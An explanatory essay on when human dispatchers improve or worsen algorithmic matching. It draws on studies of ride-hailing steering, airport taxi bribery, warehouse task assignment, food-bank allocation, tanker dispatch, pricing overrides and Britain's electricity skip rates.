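There is good evidence that some algorithms steer work. In *Driving the Drivers*, Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024) studied a large Asian ride-hailing company they call Platform X. The company usually offers a trip to drivers within three kilometres and gives priority to those with higher scores. A driver's score is the total points they earned in the past 30 days. Drivers get points for the hours they work, with more points per hour at times the company chooses. One driver's screen showed a score of 236.6, higher than 66 per cent of drivers in the city. At the average of 0.3 points per trip, reaching that score takes about 790 trips, or 26 a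 day.

The drivers the algorithm favoured earned 8 per cent more per hour than the others under the same fares. They got more requests, waited less for each one, and had passengers who cancelled less often. Chen and colleagues ruled out three other explanations for the gap: that these drivers chose better places to work, were choosier about trips, or drove faster.

The company benefits because a reward at one time of day can attract drivers at another. Suppose many people want to drive in the evening but few do late at night. Raising fares at night would attract drivers but put off passengers. The company can instead give the better evening trips to people who also drive at night. Buchholz (2024), who discussed the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission, treated this as a use of market power because workers value flexible hours and the company profits by subsidising only the hours they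 like less.

Chen and colleagues estimated who gains and who loses by modelling the market without the preference. With fares held fixed, the company's revenue fell by 12 per cent and the total benefit to the company, passengers and drivers fell by 7 per cent. When the company could reset its fares, it raised them by 7.8 per cent. About 10 per cent more drivers switched to flexible schedules, and those who switched were 3.5 per cent better off.

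Young, male and local drivers gained the most from removing the preference. Drivers from elsewhere lost, because they tend to work long hours anyway and the preference rewards them for it. The effect on women was unclear, because more of them prefer flexible hours but those who work long schedules were especially likely to lose. The company did not remove the preference, so all these figures depend on the model's assumptions about how drivers and passengers would react.

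Platform X's preference is not favouritism as defined above, because it helps the company have drivers available when passengers need them, and the app shows every driver how to earn points. Cancelling it for the sake of fairness would move money from passengers and migrant drivers to local drivers who want flexible hours. That may be right, but a dispatcher should not be deciding, trip by trip, whose interests should count.

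A dispatcher would also probably not notice the steering. A dispatcher checking a single match may see that a more distant driver got the trip, but that is often correct, as the haulage example showed. An 8 per cent gap in earnings appears only over many trips. If a driver's earnings typically vary by 40 per cent from hour to hour, detecting the gap reliably takes roughly 400 hours of records from each group. A dispatcher who approves matches one by one cannot make that comparison, though an analyst with the company's data can.

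It is also unclear whether people who noticed the steering would correct it, since Platform X's employees work for a company that profits from the preference. Matching by hand can also produce lopsided results. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a charity programme in Indiana that sends food banks truckloads of food that buyers have rejected. One employee chose the recipients, and a small percentage of the possible recipients got most of the donations.

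The paper does not suggest that this employee had favourites. The job included checking whether each food bank could take a load, so it would have been natural to start with the ones that usually said yes. But someone who unintentionally produces a skewed pattern is unlikely to be good at spotting one in an algorithm's work. Researchers could test this directly by giving dispatchers a deliberately skewed recommender and measuring whether their overrides made the assignments more even. Without such tests, the idea that dispatchers correct unfair algorithms is mostly unsupported.

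### Dispatchers who sold places in the queue

The opposite argument is that removing the human dispatcher removes favouritism, because software can't take bribes or favour friends. New York's airports show why this argument is attractive.

In April 2024, the Queens District Attorney announced bribery charges against nine taxi dispatchers at Kennedy Airport (*Airport Taxi Dispatchers Charged With Taking Bribes*, 2024). Prosecutors alleged that between January 2022 and February 2024 the dispatchers took more than $12,000, often in payments of $5 to $10 a trip, to let drivers collect passengers without first waiting in the holding lot. The law presumes the dispatchers innocent unless a court convicts them.

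The rule at Kennedy is first come, first served. Dispatchers there need judgement to keep the terminals from getting congested, but they do not need it to decide which driver is next. Letting them change the order therefore does little for the service and allows them to sell places in the queue.

Selling a place also does very little harm to any one driver. The district attorney in an earlier case said that on busy days thousands of taxis pass through the terminals in an eight-hour shift. If the number is 3,000, a taxi leaves about every ten seconds, and a two-hour queue holds 750 taxis. A driver who pays to skip the whole queue saves two hours, and each of the 750 drivers behind loses about ten seconds. The losses also total two hours, but no single driver would notice theirs. But drivers do notice a taxi going past the lot, and complaints led to the investigation.

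In a similar case in 2014, after an anonymous call, prosecutors charged 16 Kennedy dispatchers with taking $10 payments from undercover drivers. The following year, after drivers complained, prosecutors accused eight LaGuardia dispatchers of the same thing, according to NBC New York's *8 LaGuardia Airport Taxi Dispatchers Accused of Taking Bribes From Cabbies*. The LaGuardia dispatchers earned $15 an hour, so a $10 bribe was worth 40 minutes' pay. UPI (2015) reported that the authorities had been trying to stop the practice for decades.

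During the first of these investigations, the dispatchers' employer developed an electronic system that tracks taxis by radio tag. QNS reported that the system closed the gaps dispatchers had exploited. But if the 2024 charges are true, people at the airport could still let a taxi through out of turn. Automation also did not end paid queue-jumping by outsiders. *Queens Men Sentenced To Prison For Conspiring To Hack The Taxi Dispatch*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reports that two men went to prison for selling places in the electronic queue at $10 each, for up to 1,000 trips a day.

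Payments to dispatchers can also become routine. The broadcaster KQED reported on San Francisco taxi companies in the early years of ride-hailing, when many drivers rented a cab by the shift. In a survey of 621 drivers for the city's transport agency, 61 per cent said they always tipped company staff, and 55 per cent of those, or about a third of all the drivers surveyed, said they had to. Average payments ranged from $4.47 on an ordinary shift to $8.95 on a Friday or Saturday night, when drivers earn more.

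One driver described waiting three hours for a cab while others handed over $20 and left at once. Another said that after he stopped paying he regularly got cars that broke down. At one company, drivers drew numbers for the available cabs, but a payment to the dispatcher still improved their chances. A random draw does not prevent favouritism if the person running it can ignore the result.

Some drivers thought it natural to tip dispatchers, since they lived partly on tips themselves. Several companies denied that the tipping happened. City rules banned even voluntary payments, but the agency had never cited anyone for them. A driver who complained would have had to sign a declaration and attend a hearing, and would then have depended on the same dispatcher for a cab the next day.

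An algorithm can also stop workers from discriminating against customers. *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms*, a study of ride-hailing, reports that drivers' discriminatory refusals disappeared when an algorithm assigned trips instead of letting drivers choose them. The study concerned drivers, but the same reasoning applies to a dispatcher who avoids certain customers.

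### Hiring halls and rotation

Dockworkers replaced this kind of discretion with a rule long before dispatch software existed. In the early twentieth century, many American dockworkers found work through the "shape-up", in which they gathered at the pier and a hiring boss picked the workers for the day. There were usually more workers than jobs, so a boss could demand part of a worker's wages or refuse to hire someone who had complained.

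After a long strike on the Pacific coast in 1934, arbitrators moved hiring into halls that employers and the union ran jointly, with a dispatcher chosen by the union. The halls rotated jobs among workers. In a common version, called "low man out", the next job goes to the available worker with the fewest hours so far. New York kept the shape-up until 1953, when a new commission set up by New York and New Jersey replaced it with regulated hiring centres.

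The Pacific halls still had a human dispatcher, but rotation left that person little to decide. This simple rule did much to prevent favouritism, as people now expect an algorithm to do, because anyone in the hall who knew each worker's hours could check whose turn it was. The workers could also replace a dispatcher who cheated.

Rotation gives the job to the worker with the fewest hours, who may not be the best one for it. It also does not determine who gets onto the list, so favouritism can move to that decision instead.

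### How workers respond to an algorithm

Workers may care about fairness even when nobody is cheating. Bai, Dai and colleagues tested this in a warehouse belonging to the Chinese retailer Alibaba (*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, 2022). The workers were pickers, who collect the goods on a list from the shelves. Half of the 50 pickers scanned a barcode to get each list from an algorithm. The other half got their lists from a person who seemed to be choosing them but secretly followed the same algorithm, according to Washington University's Olin Blog. The lists were equally difficult in both groups.

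Over two weeks and 4,486 lists, workers who believed an algorithm chose their lists were 17.9 per cent more productive. The difference was 15.6 per cent after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics, the time of day and the workload, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. These workers also rated the process as fairer, and the gains were largest among those most sensitive to fairness. A second field experiment gave similar results. So did two online experiments in which Americans imagined doing the job, although these measured only how fair the process seemed.

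Bai attributes the gain to workers' trust in the procedure, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*. It did not come from removing actual favouritism, because the person in the experiment gave nobody better or worse work. A company could therefore lose productivity even with an honest dispatcher, if workers suspect favouritism. In Peru, by contrast, making the workloads themselves more even brought no detectable gain.

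The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small, and there is also some doubt about its cause. Pickers had previously taken a printed list from a pile on a table. If a manager now handed out the lists instead, they may have wondered why. Part of the gap may therefore be harm from introducing a person rather than a benefit from the algorithm. The experiment cannot separate the two because no group kept using the pile.

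Other experiments have found that workers are less motivated under an algorithm, partly because they doubt it can treat them with respect or understand their situation. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reviews this conflicting evidence and notes that productivity rises when workers value consistency and impartiality, particularly if they expect a human manager to be biased. That fits the warehouse, where the lists were routine and workers mainly worried about getting a harder one than the next person. A driver with an ill child might prefer a dispatcher who can make an exception.

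Trust in an algorithm can also be misplaced. Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 435 Uber drivers for *Analyzing the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Managerial Algorithms* and found that those who thought the matching was fair were more satisfied with their jobs. But drivers see only their own offers, so they can easily believe the matching is fair when it is not.

### Writing fairness into the rule

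An organisation can make fairness part of the matching rule instead of asking a person to watch for unfairness. Mertzanidis and colleagues did this for the Indiana charity's Food Drop programme, with software that went live in April 2024. When a driver reports a rejected load, the software finds the food bank nearest to the driver and the one nearest to the destination. It offers the load to whichever has received less food so far per person it serves.

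Suppose the food bank near the driver has received 30,000 pounds of food for 10,000 people, and the one near the destination has received 4,000 pounds for 2,000 people. The load goes to the food bank near the destination, even though it serves fewer people, because it has received two pounds per person and the other has received three.

When each load goes to whichever of two randomly chosen food banks has received less, a food bank that gets ahead is passed over until others catch up. Comparing just two is enough to keep the gap between the food bank that has received the most and the average about the same, however many loads arrive. If loads went to food banks at random, that gap would keep growing.

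The rule also limits the detour, keeping the whole trip to at most 3D, where D is the length of the shortest trip from start to destination through any food bank. The food bank nearest the start is at most D away, so a driver could go there, return to the start and drive directly to the destination in three legs of at most D each. Driving straight from the food bank to the destination cannot be longer than going back through the start. The same reasoning works in reverse for the food bank nearest the destination. Mertzanidis and colleagues also prove that no rule with a limit below 3D can guarantee meaningful fairness in every case.

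The table compares four rules in simulations for Indiana. It shows how much food per person the best-served food bank received relative to the worst-served one, and how far drivers went relative to their shortest possible trip.

| Rule for choosing the food bank | Best-served relative to worst-served | Average trip | Longest trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest trip | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Food Drop's rule | 1.0015 | 1.12 | 2.93 |
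| Least food so far, anywhere in the state | 1.0007 | 2.34 | 34.3 |
| Least food so far, within 60 extra miles | 1.0012 | 1.11 | 2.5 |

Always taking the shortest trip gave some people twice as much food as others, although nothing in the rule favoured anyone. Food Drop's rule removed nearly all of that gap but required 12 per cent more driving. The 60-mile rule did slightly better in Indiana but worse in California, where the best-served food bank got 20 per cent more per person than the worst-served.

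These results describe the very long run. Each simulation covers about 137 years, because it had 50,000 donations and the average donation was set to the amount of food the programme receives in a day. The shares became nearly equal long before the end, but they will be less even over a single year. The results also don't cover refusals, which real food banks can make. After five refusals, Food Drop's software passes the load to a person. Human discretion is fairly safe at that point, because few people would pay for a load that five food banks have turned down.

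Somebody has to define fairness before it can be written into a rule, and the definition can hide a problem. In *HCRide*, Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025) propose a ride-hailing algorithm that aims to give passengers in the same area and hour about the same wait. Between areas, the expected wait depends on how many passengers there are for each driver who prefers to work there. In tests on past trips from Shenzhen and New York, the method improved efficiency by about 2 per cent and fairness by 5 to 8 per cent compared with existing methods.

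However, if drivers avoid a poor district, this definition treats longer waits there as fair. It also relies on preferences estimated from where drivers have worked before. If an earlier algorithm kept sending a driver to an unpopular area, the new one may count that area as one the driver prefers. A reviewer is unlikely to find such problems by checking individual matches, but might find them by examining the rule.

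### When a person helps and when a rule does

A dispatcher is most likely to reduce favouritism if they can see the whole pattern of assignments, gain nothing from favouring anyone and must record why they override the algorithm. A dispatcher who works alone, controls something scarce and gives no reasons for their decisions is more likely to add favouritism. A fixed rule is then safer, as long as someone outside the company can check it.

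Replacing a dispatcher with an algorithm can remove the person who took bribes, but it can also make favouritism harder for workers to see. Drivers at the airports could watch other taxis skip the line, and their complaints helped to expose the bribery. Drivers who use an app cannot see one another's offers, so they may not notice when the matching is unfair. Someone else, such as a union, an auditor or a regulator, then needs access to the full records. European courts have ordered some ride-hailing platforms to give drivers more of their data.

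Who should check assignments depends on who could profit from distorting them. Dispatchers can sell individual favours, but a rule that fixes the order of assignments removes most of that opportunity. If the company profits from the rule itself, as Platform X does, its own dispatchers are a weak check on it. How much anyone can gain also depends on how scarce the work is. When ride-hailing drew drivers away from San Francisco's taxi companies, the companies struggled to fill their shifts, and drivers were under less pressure to pay dispatchers.

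Records let reviewers check both dispatchers and rules. Suppose 20 equally qualified drivers share 100 good runs, an average of five each. If the runs were assigned at random, the chance that at least one of them would get 14 or more is about one in a hundred. A driver with 14 is therefore worth a closer look, though there may be a good reason, such as several family emergencies. To distinguish this from favouritism, the reviewer needs the recorded reasons and the requests that the dispatcher refused. The dispatcher can record "family emergency" without giving details of a child's illness.

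A dispatcher who takes a bribe will not record it in the log, so the reviewer also needs a record that the dispatcher does not control. At Kennedy, the ticket each driver gets on leaving the holding lot shows the taxi's number and the time. If the airport also recorded pick-ups automatically, it could look for taxis that had picked up a passenger without either that ticket or a valid shorty.

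## What overrides and reviews cost in efficiency

Even a dispatcher who never favours anyone makes a service less efficient in some ways. The costs are of four kinds:

- Worse matches: the dispatcher may choose a match that is worse than the recommended one.
- Damage to the rest of the plan: the dispatcher may use a driver whom another load needed more.
- Delay: drivers and customers wait while the dispatcher decides.
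- Staff time: the service pays the dispatcher to look at matches, including those that turn out to be fine.

Worse matches and damage to the plan arise only when the dispatcher overrides something. Delay and staff time arise with every review.

Of the efficiency losses an override can cause, those in the rest of the plan are the easiest to miss. In the haulage example, the dispatcher's switch saves 4 km on load 1 but makes the whole plan 14 km longer, so a firm that looked only at load 1 would record a saving.

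A firm can also measure delay in kilometres. If drivers A and B each wait 30 seconds while the dispatcher checks the plan, the firm loses a minute of driving, or 1 km at 60 km/h, in addition to the dispatcher's wages.

### When an override pays for itself

Replacing the 26 km plan with the 40 km plan adds 14 km of driving if the distances on the screen are right. But suppose the dispatcher knows that a road closure has lengthened driver A's trip to load 2 from 12 km to 40 km. The recommended plan would then take 14 + 40 = 54 km. The alternative avoids the closed road and is still 40 km, so the override saves 14 km.

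Whether a dispatcher's overrides are worth having therefore depends on how often they are right, and on how much is at stake each time. Let r be the share of plans that the dispatcher overrides and p the chance that an override is right. Let G be the gain from a right override, L the loss from a wrong one, and c the cost of reviewing one plan. The average value of having the dispatcher is then:

value per plan = r × [p × G − (1 − p) × L] − c

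The part in square brackets is the average result of an override. The firm gets this result only on the share r of plans that the dispatcher changes, but it pays c for every plan.

If G and L are both 14 km and reviews cost nothing, the dispatcher has to be right more than half the time. Suppose instead that each review costs 1 km and the dispatcher overrides one plan in ten. Over 100 plans, the reviews cost 100 km and the dispatcher makes ten overrides. If nine are right and one is wrong, they save 9 × 14 − 14 = 112 km, which covers the cost. If only eight are right, they save 84 km, and the firm would do better without the reviews. To break even, the dispatcher has to be right about 86 per cent of the time. If each review cost more than 1.4 km, even a dispatcher who was never wrong would lose the firm money.

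A dispatcher who overrides more plans spreads the cost of reviewing over more overrides. If the dispatcher overrides 40 per cent of plans, the share of overrides that must be right to break even falls to 59 per cent. But dispatchers presumably start with the cases they are surest about, so the extra overrides are likely to be right less often.

A right override can also save more than a wrong one loses. If a right override prevents a wasted trip of 100 km and a wrong one still loses 14 km, a dispatcher who overrides one plan in ten needs to be right only about 21 per cent of the time to break even. The firm can therefore benefit from a dispatcher's overrides even when most of them are wrong. The share of wrong overrides is a poor measure of a dispatcher unless the firm also knows what the right ones prevented.

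### When dispatchers follow only part of a plan

The formula covers only cases where the dispatcher accepts or replaces the whole plan. But in a large fleet, dispatchers accept some matches and refuse others, and the accepted ones may have made sense only in combination with the refused ones.

If driver B were 17 km from load 2 instead of 30, assigning the nearest pairing first would take 10 + 17 = 27 km, and the joint plan would still take 26 km. The joint plan would save 1 km, but A would drive 2 km further than to the nearest load so that B could take load 1.

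If the dispatcher sends A to load 2 as recommended but refuses to use B, a spare driver has to come 20 km to load 1, and the total is 12 + 20 = 32 km. If the firm had assigned the nearest pairing first, A would have gone to load 1 and the spare driver would have come 20 km to load 2, for a total of 30 km. The joint plan is 1 km better when the dispatcher uses B and 2 km worse when the dispatcher refuses. If refusals happen more than one time in three, assigning the nearest pairing first is better on average. Rerunning the algorithm after the refusal would avoid the loss, but only if A has not yet set off.

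Powell, Towns and Marar (2000), in *On the value of optimal myopic solutions for dynamic routing and scheduling*, used a simulation of truckload haulage to compare plans that were optimal for the loads known at the time with plans that were greedier to varying degrees. Changes in customer demand or travel times could upset a plan, as could dispatchers who did not adopt every recommendation. When uncertainty was fairly high, the optimal plans did only slightly better than the greedy ones, and one of the less optimal methods beat the optimal one under a wide range of conditions.

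The two-driver example shows one way this can happen. In an optimal plan, one driver often takes a longer trip so that another can take a much shorter one. The longer trip is wasted if the shorter one never happens, whether because a dispatcher refuses it, the customer cancels or the driver gets stuck in traffic. In a greedy plan, each match is more likely to be worth making on its own.

Some of the efficiency lost to overrides can't be traced to any particular override. A firm whose dispatchers often refuse recommendations may have to use a cruder algorithm, which is less efficient even on days when nobody refuses anything. Estimates of an optimal plan's savings are also too high for such a firm if they assume that dispatchers will carry out the whole plan.

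### Schneider's tanker fleet

The haulier Schneider National also has a tanker division, which carries chemicals and fuels. *Dispatch Optimization in Bulk Tanker Transport Operations* (Gifford, Opicka and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender that the company introduced in this division between May 2016 and May 2017. The division has about 1,000 drivers and 1,600 tankers, and dispatches 350 new orders a day.

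For each order, a planner needs a clean tanker that suits the chemical, a place to wash it afterwards, and often two or more drivers, because loading or unloading can take from several hours to more than a day. Changing the tanker may change which wash site and drivers are best, so a single override can affect many other orders.

Even after washing, a tanker's three previous loads may also determine what it can carry next, and some customers have their own rules about this. These rules used to be scattered across PDFs, spreadsheets and word-processor files. Planners often took 30 minutes to find and check a suitable tanker, and sometimes kept tankers idle because they weren't sure what was allowed.

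Schneider put the rules into a database. The strictest entries cover a particular customer's own compounds, while broader ones cover groups such as dyes and inks, or properties such as odour. The software can now filter the tankers for an order in about a twentieth of a millisecond, and the whole check takes a planner at most three to five minutes. When a customer rightly rejects a tanker, staff add the reason to the database so the mistake doesn't happen again. Planners no longer have to override a match to enforce a recorded rule.

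Schneider estimated that the new system was worth more than $4 million a year. About $2 million of this came from lower costs, mainly because trucks drove fewer unpaid miles. Another $2.1 million was extra revenue, mainly from getting more work out of the same drivers and tractors. The number of planners also fell from 16 to 13 while they handled 900 more orders than a year earlier, which Gifford and colleagues count as a 28 per cent rise in productivity.

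The company achieved this even though its planners often rejected the recommendations. The goal was for people to accept 80 to 90 per cent of them with little or no review, but the compliance rate was 60 per cent for drivers and 75 per cent for tankers. Gifford and colleagues expected to reach the goal by tuning the model, but they wrote that no such system can capture everything relevant about the real world. Some overrides probably added to the savings and others reduced them, and the compliance rates don't show which effect was larger.

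The planners' screen does help them see how an override would affect the rest of the plan. For alternatives to the recommended choice, it shows a "reduced cost", which is the least by which the total cost must rise if the planner insists on that alternative. The true rise can be larger. In the haulage example, the reduced table produced by the Hungarian method shows zero for sending driver A to load 1. But that switch leaves driver B with only load 2, and the table shows 14 km for that pairing. Someone who looked only at A's figure would think the switch added no distance. Gifford and colleagues therefore describe these figures as partial guidance for planners.

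Slow reviews at Schneider can also waste planners' time because the recommendations keep changing. The software makes a new plan about every ten minutes, and by then about 10 per cent of the order information has changed. As a result, about 20 per cent of the recommended tanker routes and 10 per cent of the drivers' schedules typically change too. A planner who spends half an hour on one order may reject a match that the software has already dropped.

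Five of the six authors worked for Schneider, so they had an interest in the project looking successful. They compared June to August 2017 with the same months a year earlier and removed differences they considered unrelated to the software. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, particularly because the company also merged the jobs of choosing tankers and choosing drivers. The savings came partly from organising the rules, which might have helped planners even without an optimiser. The case is good evidence that a recommender can be worthwhile even with frequent overrides, but it does not show how much efficiency those overrides lost.

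### What happens when people reject good recommendations

A pilot described in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring that loss of efficiency. A city department had to decide which restaurants to inspect. The task resembles dispatch because there are too few inspectors to visit every restaurant, and a visit to a clean one uses time they could have spent at a dirty one.

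An earlier working paper of the same title, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes the design. The department made three rankings of restaurants, one based on the inspectors' own judgement, one on each restaurant's average number of past violations, and one on a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. It mixed the top restaurants from each ranking in random order and gave the lists to inspectors over four two-week periods. The inspectors could still choose where to go.

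The restaurants chosen by the algorithms had over 50 per cent more violations than those chosen by the inspectors. The simple average did nearly as well as the machine-learning model. However, inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves.

A simplified example shows how much this can waste. Suppose a list has 100 restaurants picked by inspectors, with two violations each, and 100 picked by an algorithm, with three each. The inspectors visit all of their own picks and half of the algorithm's, and find 350 violations in 150 visits, or 2.33 per visit. They would find two per visit if they visited only their own picks and three if they visited only the algorithm's, so they get a third of the possible improvement.

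The inspectors might have had good reasons for their choices that the count of violations leaves out. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether they had saved travel time, caught up on overdue inspections, or concentrated on serious violations or popular restaurants, and found little sign of any of these. The published version is somewhat more favorable to the inspectors. In it, Kim and colleagues write that the better predictions "do not fully translate" into better decisions, and that inspectors were partly considering other goals but did not substantially improve on them overall.

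Violations are known only for restaurants that inspectors visited. If inspectors skipped the algorithm's weaker suggestions and visited its stronger ones, the algorithm would look better than it was. Glaeser and colleagues tested for this and found little evidence that it could explain the full gap. The pilot covered a single department, but all 55 inspection departments that Kim and colleagues interviewed gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose.

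### What happened when a company blocked overrides

The most direct way to measure the effect of overrides is to block some of them at random and compare the results. The online fashion retailer Zalando did this with prices. As in dispatch, an algorithm decides by default, and a manager who thinks it is wrong can step in.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an algorithm sets a weekly discount of up to 70 per cent for each product in each country, to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Managers who specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then propose a larger discount. Their interventions accounted for about 7 per cent of daily prices, on products that brought in about 15 per cent of revenue and 7 per cent of profit.

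These managers may know about a new fashion before it shows up in sales data. But they have to set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can set a different one in each. A discount that clears unwanted stock in one country may reduce profit in another where the product is selling well. A manager, like a dispatcher who looks at a single load, may improve the part they are thinking about and make the total worse.

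The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to its business, Zalando included only interventions that its software predicted would do relatively badly. It blocked them for some products and allowed them for others. Blocking raised profits, and the gain was largest for the interventions predicted to do worst.

That result shows that some overrides are harmful, but it doesn't show how overrides perform in general, because the company had picked out the ones it expected to fail. The second experiment therefore covered 650,000 products across the whole range in eight countries. Blocking every intervention reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits.

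Interventions varied around this average. Those that the software expected to do well did raise profits. As before, blocking those it expected to do badly appeared to help, but this time the gain was not statistically significant, probably because the group contained too few products for a precise estimate.

Under the formula, the gains and losses in profit from overriding roughly cancelled out, which left the managers' time as a cost. But the extra revenue was worth something to a company with a revenue target, and an effect too small to detect may still be worth money across 650,000 products. Three of the four authors worked at Zalando, but their comparison was randomised, unlike the one at Schneider, and their result made neither the managers nor the algorithm look clearly better.

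### Cheaper units that Britain's control room passes over

Electricity dispatch offers a much larger record of decisions that depart from the cheapest match. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps supply and demand equal in Great Britain by paying power stations, batteries and other units to raise or lower their output at quoted prices. If the control room uses one unit when a cheaper one is available, it has "skipped" the cheaper one.

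NESO's *Skip rates* excludes units that engineers could not have used in time, or whose use would have overloaded a power line. NESO then calculates how much energy each remaining unit would have supplied if the control room had always taken the cheapest one left. The skip rate is the share of this energy that the control room took from a more expensive unit instead. In July 2026, the control room skipped 241 of the 615 gigawatt-hours that the cheapest choices would have supplied, a rate of 39 per cent.

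The table shows the rates for months with figures for both years. The rates come from *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026) and, for July, from NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026).

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% | 42% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% | 39% |

The average for January to June 2026 was 31 per cent, just above the target of 30. Most of the improvement on the previous year had disappeared by July. NESO links this to changing conditions and periods of very low or negative prices. Engineers sometimes committed slower power stations early to be safe and kept the faster batteries in reserve. When conditions changed, they needed the batteries less than they had expected.

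The cost of a skip depends on the difference in price, so even a skip rate of 40 per cent may waste little money. If a battery offers energy at £80 per megawatt-hour and the control room takes it from a gas plant at £100, each megawatt-hour costs £20 more than necessary. If the gas plant charges £81, the extra cost is £1 per megawatt-hour, but the skip counts just as much towards the rate.

The estimated cost of skips is small compared with what NESO spends on balancing. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) puts it at £26.56 million from January to September 2025, or about £3 million a month, while NESO's total balancing costs in July 2026 were £302 million. For units that raised their output, skips added about 6 per cent to what the cheapest choices would have cost. NESO calculated the skip figures, and a consultancy it hired repeated the calculation and got exactly the same results.

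Even the £26.56 million is probably too high for the skips it covers. The calculation assumes that engineers knew exactly how much energy they would need, and it treats each five-minute period separately, so a nearly empty battery can appear available again and again. But the figure leaves out actions that NESO took to keep power lines within their limits, and LCP Delta recommends examining those too.

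Skips can also have causes other than human overrides. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports on an investigation that ended in April 2026 and examined 25 possible causes. Individual engineers' discretion had only a weak effect, accounting for less than half a percentage point of the skip rate. The dispatch software and the advice it gave engineers each had a moderate effect, of up to two points. Contracts that hold some units in reserve were among the strongest influences. Those units appear to have been skipped while doing what NESO had paid them to do.

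These ratings are rough. The investigators warned that the analysis of individual engineers had clear limitations, and many of the causes interacted. But if the ratings are approximately right, replacing the engineers with the existing software would not remove most of the skips.

### What automated dispatch changed

NESO began automating part of this work in December 2023 with the Open Balancing Platform, which chooses among batteries and small units and can send hundreds of instructions with one command. Before then, engineers could find it easier to dispatch one large gas plant than dozens of batteries. Limited staff time and delays can therefore lead to a worse match even if nobody prefers that outcome.

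Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the average daily number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347 per cent, and the energy they covered rose by 425 per cent. Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, writes in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the control room took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds.

Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because companies were building many more batteries. The skip rate accounts for this, but NESO did not keep the data needed to calculate it until December 2024, a year after the platform started. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reported a complaint by a trade body for storage companies that the skip rate for large batteries averaged 80 per cent between November 2022 and May 2023. That figure was calculated differently, so the fall since then does not measure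 the effect of automation.

The comparable skip rate for batteries fell from an average of 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). But in July 2026 it was about 44 per cent, the same as a year before. Over that year, the battery energy among the cheapest choices grew from 138 to 374 gigawatt-hours, so the control room was using far more of it while skipping the same share.

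Market analysts at Modo Energy are less impressed. They found that batteries offered more than twice as much extra output in the summer of 2026 as in the summer before, while NESO took almost the same amount. This is consistent with the skip rate, which counts only energy that was cheaper than what the control room used, because batteries can offer much more without being the cheapest choice more often. But the amount NESO buys matters more to a battery owner than whether it had a good reason to buy from someone else.

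While skip rates were falling, NESO also gave engineers a tool that shows when they are skipping a unit, trained them to avoid skips and got better data from battery owners. It added dispatch engineers too, including one post it describes as full-time battery dispatch with cover at all hours. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes between four and five people working 37 hours each, before holidays and sickness. Automation may have reduced the work per instruction, but the control room still needed more staff.

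Taking the cheapest unit can raise the total cost. On a windy day, the power lines out of Scotland may be full, so NESO pays a battery there to stop discharging. The battery keeps its energy, and its owner schedules it to discharge again later. If the lines are still full, NESO pays a second time to stop the same energy. Each payment may be the cheapest action available at that moment. Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that this repetition added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to costs in 2025, well above the estimated cost of the skips that LCP Delta checked.

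An engineer who expects this may pass over the battery and pay a wind farm or power station to reduce its output. This may lower the total cost, but the control room records the decision as a skip. The same problem arose in the simulation of truckload haulage, where the best plan for the present moment was not always the best one to follow.

Engineers have not handled these cases consistently, which makes it hard for battery owners to know what to expect. In October and November 2026, NESO consulted on several remedies. One would have the control room reduce generators' output before batteries' output whenever both are behind a full line. Engineers would no longer have to decide in each case whether the cheapest action was worth taking.

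## Whether people can tell which recommendations to reject

An override helps only if the dispatcher's choice is better than the recommendation. Dispatchers can accept bad advice, which is called automation bias, as when they send a truck to a locked gate because the software recommended it. They can also reject good advice because they distrust the software, as when they pass over a suitable driver because it made a mistake last week. This is called algorithm aversion.

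*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong recommendation, and an omission error by missing a problem that the system did not flag. An emergency dispatcher who overlooks a cardiac arrest because no alert appeared has made an omission error.

Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks whose answers people could in principle check, such as finding a fault in a machine, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Dispatchers face both kinds of task. They can ask a caller whether a patient is breathing but can only guess whether a driver will be late.

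### What a compliance rate leaves out

The compliance rate is the share of recommendations that people carry out unchanged. It is easy to record but measures neither bias. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and each case has only two options, so refusing a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision. The table compares three dispatchers who each refuse 20 recommendations.

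| How the dispatcher refuses | Right recommendations refused | Wrong recommendations refused | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bad advice | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| At random | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Only good advice | 20 | 0 | 60 |

All three dispatchers have a compliance rate of 80 per cent. The algorithm alone would make 80 right decisions, so only the dispatcher who refuses bad advice does better than it. The one who refuses only good advice shows both biases, because they also accept all 20 wrong recommendations.

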